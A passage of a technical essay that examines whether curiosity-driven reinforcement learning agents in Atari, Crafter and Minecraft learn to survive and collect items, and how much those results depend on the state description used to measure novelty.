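Burda and colleagues found that once RND agents in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points they could get reliably, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off bridges that disappear. A survival drive should instead keep an agent away from things that can kill it. The agents behaved similarly in Pitfall!, another Atari game. The researchers suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so the bonus for them stays high.

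These agents received the score as well as the bonus, so their exploration wasn't reward-free. But the score probably doesn't explain the behaviour, because it began after the agents had taken the points they knew how to get.

A small calculation shows why an agent might behave this way. Suppose a safe spot gives a reward of 0.1 per step, and jumping over the skull gives 0.3 per step with a 1% risk of death each time. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of rewards is 10 for staying in the safe spot. For jumping, it is about 15 if the sum stops at death, and about 20 if the sum continues and a restart is worth as much as the safe spot. The safe spot would be better if the sum stopped at death and the risk were above about 2% per step, but if the sum continues, jumping is better at any level of risk.

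The bonus can even rise when the agent loses a life. Burda and colleagues plotted it over an episode in which an agent passed through 17 rooms, opened two doors and picked up a torch for the first time. Some peaks came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and others when it lost a life. Losing a life did not end the episode in their experiments, so the agent could collect the bonus for it and keep playing.

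The agents still had to be good at surviving, because an agent that touches the skull can't keep jumping over it. RND therefore seems to teach agents to survive close to danger when the danger is unfamiliar or hard to reach. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would have stayed in a safe part of the room.

### Later experiments on Atari

A more recent reward-free experiment shows how the end-of-episode signal can make results hard to interpret. In *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, Santana, Costa and Colombini (2025) trained agents on 18 Atari games without giving them the score. Their agent consists of small network modules, some representing the present situation and others predicting the next one. Its reward is the squared difference between the prediction and what it then sees.

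After training, each agent played ten episodes. The new agent scored higher than one based on the method from the *Large-Scale Study* in 16 of the 18 games. It averaged 1,358 points against 380 in Ms. Pac-Man, and 402 against 88 in Seaquest. It scored lower in Solaris and Gravitar. Some of the differences are uncertain because the scores varied widely. In BattleZone, the new agent averaged 6,300 points with a standard deviation of more than 4,800.

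Santana and colleagues attribute several of the high scores to the agent learning to stay alive, since death ends the episode early and surviving lets it discover new states. But they treated death as the end of the game in all their experiments. Under that setting, an agent gains from living longer even if it sees only familiar states, as in the second row of the table. If the older method was trained in the same way, the setting doesn't explain why the new agent outscored it, but it could explain why either agent learned to survive. Repeating the experiment without treating death as the end of the game would show how much of the survival comes from novelty.

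Other recent work on Montezuma's Revenge is mainly about learning speed. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tests a bonus for learning progress, meaning improvement in the agent's predictions. It reports a non-trivial score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. The score doesn't show how many doors the agent opened or how long it survived.

*TopoExplore* (2026) reports how many rooms its agent found. The method builds on Go-Explore, which returns to stored places, but it prefers places around an unvisited room that is enclosed by visited ones. After a million frames, it had found a median of two more rooms than Go-Explore, and it reached the fifth room after 0.69 million frames instead of 0.99 million. But its lead had faded by two million frames.

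Methods of this kind also let an agent explore a large part of the temple with little skill at survival. The agent can go back to a stored place after dying without repeating the whole route, so it has less reason to avoid death.

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) also trained reward-free agents on Montezuma's Revenge, as well as on Breakout and Seaquest, but they did so to compare measures of behaviour.

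### Does novelty help agents survive in Crafter?

Crafter is a difficult test for the explanation that agents avoid death because it returns them to a familiar start. Every death in Crafter leads to a new random world, and Hafner's agents are rewarded for that world's novelty. An agent that has already seen everything nearby might even find more novelty by dying than by staying alive. The effect may be small in practice, since one stretch of grassland looks much like another. In either case, a novelty-seeking agent gives up less novelty by dying in Crafter than in a game with long, fixed opening levels.

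The success rates for the six achievements that don't involve collecting, making or placing something are below, in per cent of episodes.

| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 with task reward | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink water | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 80.0 | 92.0 |
| Eat a cow | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 17.1 | 89.0 |
| Eat a plant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| Defeat a zombie | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 53.1 | 84.0 |
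| Defeat a skeleton | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 31.0 |
| Wake up after sleep | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 | 92.8 | 73.0 |

Hafner writes that Plan2Explore forages for food and defeats monsters more often than the random agent "to ensure longer survival". The figures only weakly support the claim that it does so more often. Plan2Explore ate a cow in about 1 in 140 episodes, compared with 1 in 250 for the random agent, and defeated a zombie in about 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 1,000. RND did both slightly more often than Plan2Explore. When trained with the task reward, Plan2Explore's learning method defeated zombies in more than half of its episodes, so an inability to learn the skill doesn't explain its low rate without that reward.

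The rates also show that Plan2Explore ate neither a cow nor a plant in more than 99% of its episodes. A player who never eats eventually loses all its health, even if no monster attacks it, so starvation limited how long Plan2Explore could survive in nearly all episodes. It may still have outlived the random agent on average.

Drinking is the only survival skill that improves by a large amount, and there are several possible explanations. An agent that walks farther comes across more lakes, just as it comes across more trees. Drinking also raises the water level shown on the screen, which changes the image and may give the agent a bonus. Or the agent may live longer for some other reason and so have more time to find water. The success rate doesn't measure whether the agent returned to a lake when its water ran low. Measuring how often agents drink when their water is low and when it is high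 would help to distinguish a response to thirst from a general attraction to lakes.

### Sleep and the missing episode lengths

The sleep results are evidence against a survival drive. The random agent woke up after sleeping in 93.6% of its episodes, compared with 47.8% for Plan2Explore and 7.8% for RND. Falling asleep takes a single button press once the player's rest level is below its maximum, and the random agent makes that press often enough by chance.

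RND's low rate may be due to its novelty reward. A sleeping player sees little that is new, so an agent rewarded for unfamiliar images has a reason to stay awake, even if this eventually damages its health. Avoiding sleep might also protect an agent for a while, because monsters can attack a player sleeping in the open. RND's agents may also have died before they could sleep and wake up. The success rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

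RND's return late in training was 0.7, against 2.1 for the other two agents, but return gives almost no direct information about survival time. Each health point lost lowers the return by 0.1, and each point regained raises it by the same amount. A player who starts with the maximum of nine health points and dies with none therefore has a net loss of 0.9, whether it lived for 100 steps or 5,000. Sleep may explain much of the gap, since an episode in which the player never wakes up scores one point less.

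Hafner gives no episode lengths in the paper's text or tables, so his only evidence for longer survival is the achievements. The average episode length would be easy to calculate by dividing the million steps in each run by the number of episodes. Mohamed and colleagues, who describe survival as the goal of Craftax-Classic, also use achievements as their main measure.

Novelty-seeking agents may learn to avoid death because it returns them to familiar terrain. Researchers could test this explanation by training RND agents both in standard Crafter and in a version that uses the same map in every episode. If it is correct, agents should learn to live longer on the fixed map, where the starting terrain becomes familiar, than in the standard game.

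## Minecraft, and novelty judged with human knowledge

Some trained agents make iron tools in Minecraft, and a few find diamonds, but nearly all of them either received a reward for particular items or learned from people. Agents trained on novelty alone have done much less. In the most direct test, such an agent started with an axe and collected about as much wood as one that acted at random.

### Wood without a reward for wood

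Matusch and colleagues studied which intrinsic rewards correlate with task success and with human-like play. Training a new agent for every candidate reward is slow, so they recorded what a fixed set of agents saw and calculated the candidate rewards from those recordings. Seven agents each played Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge for 100 million frames. One did nothing, one acted at random, and one, PPO, learned from the task reward. The other four used RND or ICM, both forms of prediction-error curiosity, with and without the task reward. Minecraft runs more slowly, so they used only 12 million frames per agent there and left out both ICM agents.

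The Minecraft task, Treechop, rewards a player for breaking and collecting wood. The player can walk around and break blocks but can't craft, so no agent in the experiment could have made a tool.

The table gives the average task reward per step. The agents marked "novelty only" never received this reward.

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
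| Random | 0.0071 | 0.1546 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| ICM, novelty only | 0.0695 | 0.1789 | 0.0000 | – |
| RND, novelty only | 0.0786 | 0.1424 | 0.2163 | 0.0013 |
| PPO, task reward | 0.0576 | 0.7638 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| ICM with task reward | 0.1302 | 1.7379 | 1.0620 | – |
| RND with task reward | 0.0743 | 1.0993 | 4.2374 | 0.0011 |

In Minecraft, RND without the task reward came first, ahead of two agents that were learning to chop wood, but its lead was small. If one unit of reward stands for one block of wood, RND collected a block about every 770 steps and the random agent about every 830. Because the figures are rounded, the true difference could be between almost nothing and about 17%. Each agent also has only one value per game, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

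PPO did no better than the random agent either, which suggests that 12 million frames were too few for any of these agents to learn much. Matusch and colleagues also blame the short runs for the low rewards. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether novelty leads agents to gather wood in Minecraft, and a longer run could turn out differently.

The Atari results are clearer but vary more. Trained without the score as a reward, RND got 11 times as many points as the random agent in Breakout and several hundred times as many in Montezuma's Revenge, but slightly fewer in Seaquest.

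### A correlation that depends on the idle agent

Matusch and colleagues also measured input entropy, which is state entropy with images as the states. They shrank each image to 8 × 8 grey pixels, reduced each pixel's brightness to four levels, and counted how often each simplified image occurred. In Minecraft, input entropy and task reward had a correlation of 0.98 across the agents. Taken at face value, this is close to what we would expect if agents that explored more widely also gathered more.

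The correlation rests on five agents and one resource, however, and most of it comes from the agent that did nothing.

| Agent in Minecraft | Task reward | Input entropy | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.0000 | 9.41 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.0012 | 16.23 | 0.08 |
| RND, novelty only | 0.0013 | 14.80 | 0.29 |
| PPO, task reward | 0.0012 | 15.38 | 0.11 |
| RND with task reward | 0.0011 | 15.06 | 0.34 |

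An agent that never moves collects no wood and sees little, so it is far from the other four on both measures. That one distant point produces a strong correlation however the measures are related among the other four. Without the idle agent, the correlation calculated from the rounded values is about −0.17. Four agents are too few for that figure to mean much either, but it removes the reason to think that the agents with more varied input gathered more wood.

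RND without the task reward had the lowest input entropy of the four active agents, and the random agent had the highest. Matusch and colleagues suggest that turning the camera at random produces many different views. The random agent's entropy was 16.23, close to the maximum of ln 12,000,000 ≈ 16.30 for 12 million frames, which a run reaches only if no simplified image occurs twice. An agent can apparently come close to the maximum in Minecraft by looking around, without collecting anything.

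The two RND agents stand out in empowerment, which here measures how much an agent's actions determined the next image it saw. They scored higher than the random agent, but this measure covers only one step ahead and doesn't measure the use of tools or materials.

Across all 26 combinations of agent and game, the correlation between input entropy and task reward is weaker, at 0.54. This pooled correlation is statistically significant, but it includes four idle agents, one for each game. The correlations within single games, which Matusch and colleagues present only as exploratory, were 0.85 in Breakout, 0.28 in Seaquest and 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge.

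The paper's main conclusion is that input entropy correlates with human similarity, at 0.89 across the games. Human similarity is the number of simplified images seen by both an agent and human players, divided by the number seen by either. In Minecraft it was at most 0.00004, or no more than about 500 shared images in 12 million frames. The reward-free RND agent had the highest similarity there, but its behaviour could hardly be called human-like.

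### Skills that stop at walking

Later reward-free experiments in Minecraft are scarce, and they add little about gathering. Nieto, Creus and Giro-i-Nieto (2021), in *Unsupervised Skill-Discovery and Skill-Learning in Minecraft*, trained agents to develop a set of distinct skills without any task reward. The agent receives a skill number z and gets more reward the more clearly its situation s reveals which skill it is using. Over many episodes, this maximises

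I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

With four equally likely skills, H(Z) is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If each skill takes the agent to a different corner of the map, the corner identifies the skill, so H(Z | S) is zero and the agent reaches the maximum of 1.39 without needing to touch a tree.

Nieto and colleagues describe intrinsically motivated agents in general as aiming to gain resources and influence over what they can do, but their own agents learned basic navigation. The agents learned this from images alone only on simple maps, so the researchers added the player's relative position to help on more realistic ones. They gathered the initial experience with random movement in bounded maps, because they considered uniform exploration of complex three-dimensional worlds an unsolved problem. The method could hardly build a skill around an item that never appeared in that experience.

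### A pickaxe in a small arena

The clearest reward-free tool use in Minecraft comes from an experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017). It takes place in a purpose-built arena with a pickaxe and a shovel among water holes. The shovel does nothing, but the pickaxe can break a row of five diamond blocks with a cart on a track beyond them. Each episode lasts ten seconds, or 40 steps.

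The agent sets its own goals. It picks an object, such as the pickaxe, and then a random target for it, such as a position in the arena. It retrieves from memory the earlier attempt that came closest to that target, changes it slightly and tries again. Most of the time it favours objects with high learning progress, which is the agent's recent improvement in reaching targets for that object. If the pickaxe used to end up 0.5 units from a target and now ends up 0.3 units from a similar one, progress is 0.2. Progress stays at zero for an object that never moves.

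Forestier and colleagues compared this agent with several others. The table gives median results. Five blocks, each broken or whole, have 32 possible arrangements, so 3% means the agent never broke a block.

| How the agent chooses what to try | Pickaxe positions reached | Shovel positions reached | Block arrangements reached | Different cart outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 6% | 5% | 3% | 0 |
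| Goals for the cart only | 7% | 6% | 3% | 0 |
| Goals for all objects at once | 15% | 11% | 11% | 0 |
| Goals for one object, chosen at random | 35% | 27% | 77% | 162 |
| Goals for one object, chosen by learning progress | 45% | 34% | 84% | 360 |
| Objects in an order set by the researchers | 51% | 37% | 100% | 787 |

The results here support the gateway argument. Random behaviour led to the pickaxe in 0.04% of episodes and never led to the cart in 800,000 episodes. Practising movement led to the pickaxe about 10% of the time, practising with the pickaxe broke blocks about 1% of the time, and practising with blocks led to the cart about 8% of the time. Agents that aimed only for the cart made no progress, because nothing prompted them to practise the steps before it.

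The agents sought out the pickaxe because they were getting better at moving it, not because it gave them access to something else. They practised with the useless shovel for the same reason. The pickaxe's usefulness became apparent only after they had started playing with it.

The researchers also helped the agent by arranging the objects as a chain, leaving the pickaxe ready to pick up, and giving it the position of each object separately. Agents that set goals for all the objects together reached only 11% of the block arrangements, and at least a quarter of them broke no blocks. Dividing the world into objects may not explain the whole difference, since these agents also used a cruder way of varying their earlier attempts. Still, the experiment better supports the claim that an explorer will use a tool that its designer has already marked out as an object than the claim that it will find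 tools in an ordinary Minecraft world.

### Rewards for items and lessons from people

The agents that get furthest in Minecraft have a different kind of help. DreamerV3 (Hafner et al., 2023) found diamonds without human demonstrations, but it received a reward at each of twelve milestones on the way, starting with collecting a log. This shows that an agent can learn the technology tree when it is rewarded for each step, but it is little evidence of whether the agent would have learned it through curiosity.

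An OpenAI experiment shows the effect of such rewards more clearly. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) repeatedly asked an agent to obtain an item from a list of 107. They counted an item as learned when the agent obtained it on request at least 5% of the time.

- With a reward only for the requested item, the agent learned 17 items, all of them available on the surface, including dirt, saplings and some wooden tools.
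- An additional bonus for any item on the list that was new in the episode raised this to 43, including stone tools and a few iron ones.
- Limiting that bonus to items the agent couldn't yet obtain reliably raised it to about 70.
- Requesting mainly the items on which the agent's success rate was changing raised it to 82, with a few diamond items among them.

Each figure comes from a single run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. The agent gets the extra reward, which the researchers call an exploration bonus, for new items and stops getting it once they are familiar. Only items on a list that a person wrote count, so an agent that crossed a mountain range and found an unfamiliar landscape would have earned nothing. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding novelty can get an agent far up the technology tree if only items count as novel. It provides no evidence about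 what an agent would do if everything counted.

Learning from people raises a different problem, which is that the agent's behaviour reflects their goals, whatever led them to adopt those goals. For example, OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining) learned to chop trees and make pickaxes in Minecraft by imitating players in online videos.

Human play can also enter an experiment less visibly. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) tests a method for dividing recorded behaviour into skills without labels. For Minecraft, the researchers selected 500 episodes that end with VPT, an agent trained to imitate human play, successfully collecting two blocks of stone. "Unsupervised" describes how the method finds skills in these recordings, not how the agent learned to collect stone.

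### Asking a language model what to try next

Since 2023, several groups have used a language model to decide what should count as interesting for an agent. The model's training text includes a lot about games, so it can rate a first pickaxe as more important than a hundredth view of a hillside. RND has no access to this knowledge.

Wang and colleagues built Voyager (2023) around GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that is not trained during play. GPT-4 receives a description of the player's inventory, surroundings and health, along with lists of completed and failed tasks, and proposes the next task. Its instructions are to discover as many diverse things as possible, but also to become the best Minecraft player in the world. GPT-4 then writes a short program to carry out the task, using ready-made commands for actions such as mining a block or crafting an item, and Voyager stores the program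 if it works.

Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random order, the number of items fell by 93%. GPT-4 chose tasks with knowledge of Minecraft's recipes, so this ablation can't separate the effect of a general preference for variety from the effect of knowing what to make next.

ELLM, from *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du et al., 2023), is closer to the agents in Hafner's benchmark because it learns by trial and error. A language model reads a description of the agent's situation in a modified version of Crafter and suggests goals, such as chopping a nearby tree. A second program describes what the agent does. The agent gets a reward when this description closely matches a suggestion, but only once per suggestion in each episode.

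Without any reward from Crafter itself, ELLM unlocked more achievements than agents trained with RND, APT or NovelD, though fewer than an agent rewarded directly for the achievements. The first-time rule was essential, because without it the agent kept repeating a few easy goals. So neither the language model's suggestions nor novelty was enough alone.

OMNI (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on the method that Kanitscheider and colleagues used to choose which items to request. That method favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, so it can waste time on trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood and then three. OMNI therefore gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and uses it to pick which others would still be interesting. In Crafter, agents trained this way learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents that relied on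 learning progress alone. However, the agents received a reward for completing each chosen task, so OMNI tests a way of ordering a curriculum, not acquisition without task reward.

### Exploring first and naming the skills afterwards

A more recent method has a language model explore Crafter first and write the tasks afterwards (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*). The model, GPT-4o (2024), reads a text description of the game and is told only to survive as long as possible. It then reviews its actions and, for each stretch of play, writes an instruction that those actions would have fulfilled. A smaller model trains on these pairs of instructions and actions. GPT-4o observes the smaller model's play, notes its weaknesses and uses them to guide its next round of exploration.

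The table shows the results for the two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. A model counts as having learned a skill if it succeeds in at least five of ten trials when told what to do and given the items it needs. The figures for one life come from games in which the model starts with nothing. They are the reported share of the 22 achievements, converted to a count.

| Training | Qwen: skills out of 22 | Qwen: achievements in one life | Llama: skills out of 22 | Llama: achievements in one life |
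|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 2.6 | 7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o proposes tasks, then attempts them | 10 | 5.4 | 11 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o explores, then names the tasks | 11 | 5.8 | 12 | 5.9 |
| The same, with feedback | 15 | 6.7 | 14 | 7.0 |

GPT-4o, without any training in Crafter, had 15 skills and unlocked 7.8 achievements per life. Feedback clearly affected the number of skills. Its effect on achievements per life is less certain, because the gain for each model is only slightly larger than the combined standard error.

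The explorer is instructed to survive rather than to seek novelty, and Yang and colleagues prepared the data in a way that favours acquisition. They cut the recordings wherever the player's condition, inventory or surroundings changed, and kept only the last four steps before each cut. Picking up a piece of wood therefore always produces a training example, while most of a long walk across unchanging grassland is discarded. GPT-4o's feedback also points to the next step in the technology tree. In one round it recommended practising stone tools, and two rounds later it recommended preparing materials for iron tools and no longer making wooden ones.

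### Exploration or knowledge of how people play

There is a strong case that knowledge explains most of the tool-making. GPT-4o unlocked 7.8 achievements per life in a game it had never trained on, while Hafner's RND agents averaged 1.9 over a million steps of training. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o read a text description and RND worked from images, but exploration in Crafter can't explain what GPT-4o could do from the start.

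When GPT-4o proposed tasks without exploring first, fewer than 30% of the resulting examples were valid. The impossible tasks included cooking raw beef in a furnace and placing a torch in a dark cave. Minecraft has cooking and torches but Crafter doesn't, so the model was apparently drawing on knowledge of how people play a similar game.

Knowledge without exploration worked poorly. Letting GPT-4o explore before naming the tasks raised the share of valid examples to 70%, because a task that the player has just completed must be possible. ELLM needed its novelty rule to get beyond a few easy goals. When Yang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B do its own exploring, without GPT-4o, it still improved considerably, although it began with only nine skills. Qwen had no stronger player to copy, so some of the improvement must have come from what happened in the game. It may have learned new things about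 Crafter, or it may only have become more reliable at using information it already had.

A version of Crafter with invented item names and reshuffled recipes would help separate these explanations. If stone tools required a sapling and nothing in the game was called a pickaxe, knowledge of Minecraft would mislead the agent, and it could correct its mistakes only by exploring. Voyager and GPT-4o would probably lose most of their advantage at first, and how quickly they recovered would indicate how much they can discover for themselves.

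Much of what people know about Minecraft may have come from players trying things out, in which case a language model inherits the results of their exploration. Someone could cite this as evidence that exploration in general favours acquisition, but those players already knew what an axe was, and the game was designed to reward them for making one.

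## Whether agents collect items because the state description counts them

An agent without human knowledge of what items are for can still collect wood for two different reasons. Wood may lead to things the agent could not otherwise reach, such as a table and then a pickaxe, which is the gateway argument. Or the state description may include the inventory, so that standing in a familiar field with a piece of wood counts as a new state, even if the agent never uses the wood. An agent that collects wood only because the description lists it would also collect any other listed item, useful or not.

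### Piling up useless stones

Suppose there are stones scattered on the ground around the agent from the door example, which has four positions to stand in. The stones open nothing, build nothing and don't affect survival. Whether the agent gains anything by picking them up or putting them down depends on what the state description records.

| What the description records | Distinct states | Highest possible entropy |
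|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Position, and whether the agent holds a stone | 8 | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 |
| Position, and how many stones it holds, from zero to nine | 40 | ln 40 ≈ 3.69 |
| Position, and whether it holds a tool that opens six more positions | 14 | ln 14 ≈ 2.64 |

The 14 states in the last row are the four original positions without the tool and all ten positions with it. An agent that maximises state entropy should gather stones rather than fetch the tool if it has time for only one. The tool opens six further positions, and it would have to open 32 to be worth as much as gathering stones. With enough time the agent should do both, because the combination gives 140 states and a maximum entropy of ln 140 ≈ 4.94.

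A novelty bonus has a similar effect for a while. If the agent already knows the four positions well, carrying up to nine stones creates 36 unfamiliar states, while the tool creates only ten.

Some of the tool's value, like that of the stones, comes from being listed in the state description. Even a tool that opened nothing would raise the maximum from 1.39 to 2.08. Opening the door accounts for the other 0.56. Someone watching the agent fetch the tool could not tell which of these gains it had learned to pursue.

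### Swords and pickaxes

Hafner's reward-free Crafter agents could see the inventory in their image of the game. In Mohamed and colleagues' Craftax-Classic experiments, the input is a list of 1,345 entries covering the inventory, the player's condition, and the blocks and creatures in view. In both games, therefore, collecting wood produces a new observation before the agent uses it.

It is hard to say how strongly this attracts an agent. RND's bonus depends on the whole image, and a new item changes much less of it than one step sideways, which shifts nearly the whole map. Hafner doesn't report how much of the bonus came from the inventory.

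His success rates do allow an indirect check. The wood pickaxe and the wood sword require about the same resources and both appear in the inventory, but only the pickaxe leads to further items. An agent that makes tools to get further items should prefer the pickaxe. Human experts did, making a pickaxe in every game and a sword in 45% of games. RND made the pickaxe in 2.5% of its episodes and the sword in 2.6%, and Plan2Explore made each in 3.3%.

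This favours the explanation that the agents made the tools because they were new items to have. It isn't conclusive, because both agents collected stone so rarely that they may never have learned what a pickaxe does. An agent that chose actions more or less at random next to a table would also make the two tools equally often.

Fading novelty fits the equal numbers of swords and pickaxes, and it could also explain why these agents collected fewer saplings than the random agent. The gateway argument fits the sapling rates but not the equal numbers of swords and pickaxes.

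### Boxes in a hide-and-seek arena

The most direct evidence that the state description matters comes from outside the three games. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, but they did so to win a task reward. For comparison, the researchers trained agents whose reward was a count-based bonus of 0.1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to a state, and varied what counted as a state.

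The agents moved the boxes the most, and learned to navigate the arena, when the count covered only the positions of the boxes on the floor. They moved the boxes much less when the count also covered rotation and velocity, and least when it covered everything the agents could observe. With this full description, RND did slightly better than the count-based bonus.

The cleaner comparison is between the version that described only positions and the one that added rotation and velocity, because both had a single agent. The version with the full description had one to three agents, so the description was not the only difference. Each version had three training runs, and the researchers measured how far boxes moved, not whether agents used them for something. Still, the agents with simpler descriptions also did better in three of five later tests of memory and object handling.

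An agent that gets a reward only for new box positions has to move boxes, so the result for the simplest description is expected. The decline with more detailed descriptions is consistent with how quickly the number of possible states grows. Baker and colleagues divide each measured quantity into 30 bins, which gives one box 30 × 30 = 900 possible positions. Adding one angle and two components of velocity raises this to about 24 million combinations, although a later compression step merges some of them. An agent can reach new combinations by nudging a box or turning it on the spot, so it has less reason to push the box across the arena. The bonus also gives the agent little guidance when almost every state is new, because every step then brings about the same reward.

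In the stones example, the longer description gave the agent more reason to handle objects because it counted stones, which made objects a bigger source of novelty. In the arena, the longer description gave the agents less reason to handle objects because it counted velocities, which added novelty that was easier to get than moving a box a long way. Suppose the description in the stones example also recorded the scenery, with 1,000 different patterns at each position. In a run of 1,000 steps, entropy cannot exceed ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91, and the agent could reach that maximum by looking at a new pattern on every step, so handling stones could not raise it further. Something similar may have happened in the Minecraft experiment in which the random agent came close to the maximum input entropy by turning the camera.

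Other experiments confirm that the state description affects results, though they measure success at tasks rather than item collection. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), which introduced E3B, tested versions of NovelD in MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon tasks. Each version uses a count to give a bonus only for the first visit to a state in each episode, but a state can be the full screen with its text and statistics, the player's position, or the game's text message, depending on the version. The paper warns that such choices can have a large impact on performance, and that counting positions assumes the task is about navigation. If the count uses positions, the agent gets no bonus for picking up an object where it already stands. According to *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023), count-based bonuses work in complex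 environments only with prior knowledge of this kind, so researchers who use them can't simply avoid the choice.

Learning the state description doesn't remove the problem. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) trains a network on sequences of observations and actions with parts hidden, and uses its internal features to judge novelty. Without the hiding, the agent could no longer solve the Push Block task. When the researchers applied RND to learned features, the agent failed at Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. They suggest that RND's error may rise either because a state is new or because the features for an old state have drifted, and that the bonus can't distinguish the two causes.

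### An entropy maximiser with low entropy

APT is built to maximise state entropy, but Lidayan and colleagues found that in Crafter it reached lower entropy than the other trained agents, including the one that learned from the task reward. This is possible because the researchers measured entropy over different states from the ones APT uses.

Lidayan and colleagues describe a state by the kind of cell the player is facing, the contents of the inventory, and any gain in health, food, water or rest since the previous step. They count only attempts to influence the world, not movement. APT rewards an agent for spreading its experience across a learned, abstract space, and APT's input included every visible cell.

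These measures can differ widely. For example, one player could press the "do" button on grass in 1,000 different landscapes and never pick anything up, while another could stand at a single tree and collect nine pieces of wood.

| | Landscapes count as states | Faced cell and inventory count as states |
|---|---|---|
| Player among 1,000 landscapes | ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 | 0 |
| Player at one tree, with zero to nine pieces of wood | 0 | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 |

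The figures are for players that spend equal time in each state. APT may have resembled the first player, with high entropy in its own learned space and low entropy in the researchers' space. But its input also included the inventory, so differences in the inventory would have to have had little effect on distances in the learned space.

APT may also have failed at its own objective. A million steps is a short run, and the sampled episodes included early ones with many random actions. If APT had been exploring the landscape, it might also have covered more of the map than the other agents, but Lidayan and colleagues list no such difference. Calculating each agent's entropy in APT's learned space would settle the question. Higher entropy for APT than for the other agents would mean that its objective was working and the descriptions differed, while lower entropy would mean that the training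 had failed.

The choice of description affects another of their findings. Human players with higher entropy also had higher achievement scores, which Lidayan and colleagues take as a sign that entropy could be a good basis for intrinsic rewards. But their definition of a state includes the inventory, so part of the correlation follows from the definition: a player who collects wood, stone and coal passes through more states than one who collects nothing. Measuring entropy over terrain instead would show how much of the correlation remains when items don't count. They acknowledge that their calculations are sensitive to the representation.

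### Television static and Go-Explore's cells

The noisy television is the extreme case of novelty that takes no effort to find. If one of the four positions has a television that shows one of 1,000 random pictures at each step, and the state description includes the picture, the number of states rises from 4 to 1,003 and the highest possible entropy rises to ln 1,003 ≈ 6.91. An agent can get very close to that maximum by never leaving the television. Fetching the tool would add more states in principle, but the trip would take time away from the television, where almost every step brings something new.

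Real games contain milder versions of this problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, randomly repeated actions were enough to keep one agent moving back and forth between two rooms. Crafter makes the image noisy at night and generates new terrain every episode. To the extent that an exploration bonus responds to the noise or the new terrain, the agent earns it without collecting anything.

C-TeC ignores noise because noise doesn't help its networks match a moment with what follows. But Mohamed and colleagues report results only for C-TeC in their test with a noisy region, so the test doesn't show that the noise would have stopped another method.

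This filter would not remove the inert stones. An agent that holds five stones now will probably hold about five a few steps later, so the stone count helps match moments that are close in time. The stones are a harder problem than the television, because they stay where the agent puts them and respond reliably to its actions, as useful materials do.

The choice of state description is unusually easy to see in Go-Explore, which returns to stored cells. Each cell groups the situations that the algorithm treats as the same. One version forms cells by shrinking the screen to a coarse grey image, so that similar screens share a cell. Another version, for Montezuma's Revenge, defines cells using facts that the researchers chose, including the player's position, the room and the keys it holds. In that version, picking up a key turns every familiar position into a new cell, even before the key has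 opened a door.

Leaving the keys out, however, would make the algorithm treat a player at a locked door with a key and a player there without one as being in the same cell. It could then store the player without the key and return to a state where it can't open the door.

### Describing only what the agent can affect

The locked-door example suggests a reply to the whole objection. A useful description has to include whatever the agent can affect, which clearly includes the inventory. Only a player with wood can build a table, so a description that treats players with and without wood alike is a bad one. Lidayan and colleagues chose their features partly because the player "has direct control over" them, and left out incidental details such as the exact positions of trees.

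The reply is right about wood and keys, but testing whether the agent controls a feature lets too much into the state description. The agent controls how many inert stones it carries, so the stone count would stay in the description and the agent would still collect stones. It also controls a box's speed and angle, and including those made Baker and colleagues' agents move boxes less. Prediction-error curiosity with an inverse model has this test built in, since its encoder keeps whatever helps to identify the agent's last action, and picking up a stone identifies the action as well as picking up a key does.

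A stricter rule would treat two situations as the same if they leave the agent with the same possible futures, apart from how many stones it is carrying. The number of stones would then add no states, leaving four, while the tool would still have 14. Under this rule, an item counts only if it changes what the agent can do. Most of Crafter's inventory would count, because wood, stone, coal and iron are used to make other things, saplings can become food, and swords help in fights. The exception is the diamond, which no recipe in the game uses.

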